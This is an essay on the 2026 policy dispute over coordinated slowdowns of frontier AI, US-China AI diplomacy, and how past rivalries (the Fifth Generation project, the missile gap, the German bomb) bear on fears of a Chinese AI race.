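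Sacks was right that any lab can delay its own model, but the labs did need permission to slow down together. Stanciuc reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate.

Critics of the tech industry shared some of Sacks' suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous, but objected to letting the company winning it set the terms. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a $30 trillion market. Limiting the pace of development could help it stay ahead, and tighter chip controls would hurt its Chinese competitors. In May, Anthropic had argued that democracies should not squander their advantage in computing power.

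Self-interest doesn't explain everything the companies did, since letting outsiders inspect unfinished work has real drawbacks for them. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do, although it might have had other reasons to delay.

China probably mattered more to Johnson and Bessent than to Trump because, unlike him, they didn't dismiss the dangers. Both accepted some responsibility or guardrails for AI and then named China as the reason not to go further. Without a Chinese rival, they would have needed another argument, but a bill to limit the pace of development could easily have failed anyway, because Congress was already divided over AI and had passed no comprehensive law on it.

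The public statements therefore can't show what Washington would have done without China. Private records might help, especially if they showed officials discussing how much delay the lead over China allowed, because an official who was really weighing safety against that lead would have asked for an estimate. In the remarks from that week, only Amodei tied the length of a slowdown to the size of the lead.

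### The accord, the September summit and Shenzhen

By the end of September, Trump had accepted more oversight than his first reply suggested. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The US lead over China had hardly changed in two weeks. Trump's order on testing that June had been a similar move. The midterm elections were also approaching, and voters were increasingly unhappy about AI.

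The reported commitments cover inspection and do not limit the pace of development. The comparison with China seems to have been a much weaker argument against inspection than against slowing down, presumably because inspection would give up less of the lead over China.

Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet on September 24. Altman suggested that they could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, but analysts expected much less. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models, but that the two countries did not yet agree on which models to test or how (*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026).

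After the summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei's essay deserves little credit for this, because AI safety was already expected to come up at the summit and both governments had rejected his plan. But the announcement shows that two governments can refuse to slow AI development and still talk about incidents. Bessent took a similar position in early October, when he criticized "alarmism" but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

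Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control," as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Even if both leaders meant it, the promise would be hard to check without a published text, and it would not slow the training of AI models.

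Leicht and Singer think China could reverse its refusal if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In their view, Beijing was reacting to the prospect of American containment and had not permanently ruled out a slower pace. Both countries would still need ways to verify each other's compliance, and the science of verification is young.

Amodei kept the China limit in his later proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel and proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

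In December Amodei said he would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He doubted that such an agreement would last. He preferred measures including national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). Beijing objects most to chip controls and limits on distillation, so the measures he trusted to buy time could also make a global agreement harder to reach.

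## Earlier cases: technology rivalries whose facts are now known

The argument over slowing AI depended partly on what Beijing and the Chinese labs would do next, which nobody in Washington could check. Western scientists and officials also hurried because of what they believed about a competitor in three earlier rivalries: with Japan over computers in the 1980s, with the Soviet Union over missiles between 1957 and 1961, and with Germany over the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In each case, the competitor's real position is now known.

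### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation, a ten-year project to build computers that could draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. In *The Next Generation Computer*, Donahue describes it as an attempt to overtake the American computer industry.

The best-known warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist. He led one of the main groups working on expert systems, programs that imitate a human specialist by following written rules. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck argued that expert systems would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States was in deep trouble unless it organized a systematic effort of its own. Feigenbaum knew many Japanese researchers, so he was better informed than most of his readers. An American effort was also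 likely to fund his field.

According to *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, European officials heard about the project at a conference and concluded that Japan had a better way of organizing industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. Britain then set up the Alvey Programme and the European Commission set up ESPRIT, both of which funded research in information technology. The US military's research agency started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent roughly $1 billion over ten years. *Project START* also lists MCC, an American research consortium, among the responses.

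Japan's researchers built part of what they had planned. By 1992 they had working computers with hundreds of processors that ran logic programs quickly. But ordinary computers had improved so much that few customers wanted specialized ones, and Japan did not take over the industry. Feigenbaum was right about Japan's ambition, but he misjudged where the technology was going. Later progress in AI came mostly from neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules.

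The American program didn't produce the thinking machines its planners hoped for either, though it helped pay for early self-driving vehicles and parallel computers. In Europe the main benefit was cooperation. Before the 1980s, companies and universities in different European countries had almost no contact, and afterward joint research became the normal way to spend public money on technology. That judgment comes from a favorable evaluation in the Japanese project's own archive, but the benefit is plausible, and it didn't depend on Japan succeeding.

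Rivalry with Japan accelerated Western governments' spending on AI, and some of that acceleration was useful. It also distorted the spending to the extent that governments funded rule-based AI because Japan had chosen it. Western governments had spent most of the money by the time Japan's results were clear.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. That October it launched Sputnik, the satellite to which Andreessen compared R1. In December, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). A force of that size might have destroyed most American bombers before they could take off.

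The analysts monitored the missile's test flights and correctly estimated that its warhead weighed 6,000 pounds, but they knew very little about how many missiles the Soviet Union was building. In a draft briefing note from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimates, called the evidence on numbers "fragmentary and equivocal." He wrote that analysts would have preferred to give no figures, but that the threat was too important to leave out.

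They filled the gap with assumptions about what the Soviet Union could build and would want. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by announcing in February 1959 that mass production had begun, which CIA analysts accepted as fact. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare the forecasts of February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis established:

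| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Main forecast ÷ actual | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | about 9 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 35–50 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | about 7–9 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | about 4–5 | 640 |

There were signs of the mistake at the time. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but only 15 had taken place by late August. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a large program would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find them. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. But American spy planes had not photographed much of the country, so analysts could suppose that the missiles were somewhere else.

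On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane that was on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. The loss ended such flights over Soviet territory.

By August 1960, the military services and the director of the CIA disagreed widely about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963. The Air Force forecast 700, the CIA director 400, and the Army and Navy 200, which was the closest to the truth. The Air Force flew the bombers and wanted hundreds more missiles, so a high number helped its case. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so a low number helped theirs. Parkinson and Potter write that the intelligence estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes served the "short-term interests of the individual services."

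Somebody leaked the Air Force's figures to Congress, and the gap became an issue in the 1960 election, which John F. Kennedy won. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, later said in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had misread the evidence in good faith. It's not clear whether Kennedy believed in the gap.

The belief also changed how people worked. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks on the problem and did not join the pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022) quotes his later judgment that he and his colleagues had been "countering an illusory threat" and had made the world less safe.

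### How the correction came, and what it changed

In August 1960, an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of Soviet territory taken from space. The following spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. Satellite pictures from June and July 1961 showed what Soviet launch sites looked like and how few there were.

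In September 1961 analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (*National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*, 1961, reproduced by the State Department). They concluded that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to use in large numbers, and that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. Their new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the actual number was 91.

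The Air Force still disagreed. It estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. It based this partly on treating hostility as evidence of strength, arguing that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability."

McNamara concluded within about a month of taking office in January 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favor. He was right, but Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that until late 1961 nobody could rule out hidden missiles in unexplored parts of Siberia.

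The correction did affect the budget. The Air Force wanted to add 600 Minuteman missiles to the 600 already on order, and McNamara proposed adding 100. In November 1961 Taylor reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that most of the advisers who had reviewed the plan thought even McNamara's force was larger than military needs could justify, particularly given the new intelligence. The force still grew, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 launchers on submarines, according to McNamara's (1967) *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits better intelligence with letting policymakers "shift gears," which is true in the sense that they slowed the buildup, though they did not reverse it.

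Several things kept the build-up going:

- The government had already ordered most of the missiles.
- Taylor warned that the public had come to think security required "ever-increasing strategic missile forces," and that changing this attitude might take a major effort.
- The services resisted cuts. LeMay (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, objected on behalf of the Air Force that buying fewer missiles than the services had recommended was not justified.
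- McNamara believed that planners had to prepare for the "worst plausible case," so a low count of Soviet missiles today did not settle how many America would need later.

The last of these was a serious argument. Penkovsky had also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, and it did. A later estimate in the State Department's records put the number of launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964, and a late-1960s review at the National Security Archive describes a rapid build-up after that. The American missiles may have helped cause this build-up. Taylor raised that possibility in 1961, before most of the build-up on either side, and called it difficult to analyze with any confidence.

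The alarm of these years had some good results. In 1958 Congress passed a law to fund education and the government founded NASA, though both were reactions to Sputnik more than to missile forecasts. Missiles in underground silos and submarines were also harder to destroy than bombers on open runways, so each side had less reason to fear a surprise attack.

### The German atomic bomb

The fear of a German bomb had a much better basis at the start. German chemists discovered in 1938 that a uranium atom could split, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years, was afraid that Hitler would get the weapon first. In August 1939, a month before Germany invaded Poland, he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter, which also mentioned that Germany had stopped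 selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US GDP.

Germany decided against a similar effort in June 1942. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Belfield adds that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The Allies did not know about the decision, so American scientists kept trying to build a bomb before Germany did for more than two years after Germany had given up.

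In late 1944, Allied investigators following the armies into Europe found German research papers indicating that Germany had no atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after a British colleague told him there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist on the project to leave for this reason. According to Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told colleagues why he was leaving.

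Germany surrendered in May 1945, but work on the bomb continued. The war with Japan gave officials a new reason to finish it, though many of the scientists had come to Los Alamos because of Germany. That July, Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking the United States not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept it from reaching President Truman. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

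Belfield estimates that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He suggests that if they had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the great powers might have agreed to control them. This is speculation, since nobody knows what a peacetime government would have spent. It is clearer that the Manhattan Project helped another rival, the Soviet Union, which used spies to copy the project's secrets and tested a bomb in 1949.

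### What the precedents can support

Belfield argues that intelligent, well-meaning people have twice joined a race against an opponent who wasn't racing, and that AI researchers could do the same. He advises them to make sure a race exists before joining it, to be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy, and to remember that such projects can't succeed without scientists.

Readers who commented on Belfield's essay objected that he had chosen cases that fit his argument. He does mention one that doesn't. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Belfield replied that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out whether overestimating or underestimating a rival is more common. That would require a list of all fears about rivals, including the justified ones, which he would like somebody to compile.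 Without that list, we know that false alarms happen but not how likely the next alarm is to be false.

Another reader accused Belfield of hindsight, arguing that in 1939 even a small chance that Hitler would get the bomb first was a good reason to try to build one. Belfield agrees that the scientists were "arguably right" to start. The reader's argument supports the decision of 1941 but not the failure to reconsider it at the end of 1944, and the same objection applies to the missile gap.

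| | Who had the information | Who gained from alarm | What correction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Anyone could read Japan's plans, but nobody knew if they would work | AI researchers and computer companies | Very little, because it came too late |
| Missile gap | Soviet leaders, and US intelligence from 1961 | The Air Force, missile makers and opposition politicians | Growth slowed but continued |
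| German bomb | German leaders, and the Allies from late 1944 | Hardly anyone at first | One scientist resigned |

Rendall and colleagues compare today's lobbying by technology companies to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The missile gap fits well, and the Fifth Generation fits partly. The German bomb doesn't fit, because Szilard and the other refugees feared Hitler and had no budget to protect. So a warning can be inaccurate even when it isn't self-interested.

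In all three cases, accurate information would have been most useful before governments committed themselves. By the time it came, laboratories, orders and careers depended on the old belief, and people found other reasons to continue.

### How Chinese AI differs

American officials can test Chinese AI far more directly than they could test Soviet missiles. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and CAISI published its own test results in May, whereas correcting the missile forecasts took almost four years. The errors are also smaller. The missile forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, while published estimates of China's AI lag in late 2026 differ by a factor of about three.

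Chinese labs regularly release models that are only months behind the American ones, whereas Germany had no serious bomb program and the Soviet Union had only four launchers. Better measurement is therefore unlikely to show that there is no competition, though it could still show that the Chinese government isn't trying to reach AGI first.

On that question, officials are in much the same position as Kent in 1961, who had good evidence on how the Soviet missile performed but poor evidence on how many there would be. Today's testers can measure a released model, but they can't see the models that labs keep private or what China's leaders have decided. An official who infers a secret state AGI program from Beijing's hostile speeches reasons as the Air Force did when it inferred missiles from Soviet foreign policy.

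Governments controlled the bomb and missile programs, so Khrushchev could decide to wait for a better missile and Kennedy could order fewer missiles. Private companies lead AI development in both the United States and China. No official in Beijing or Washington has the same control over how fast AI develops, because companies also build it to win customers from one another. Correcting a mistaken belief about Beijing would not end that competition.
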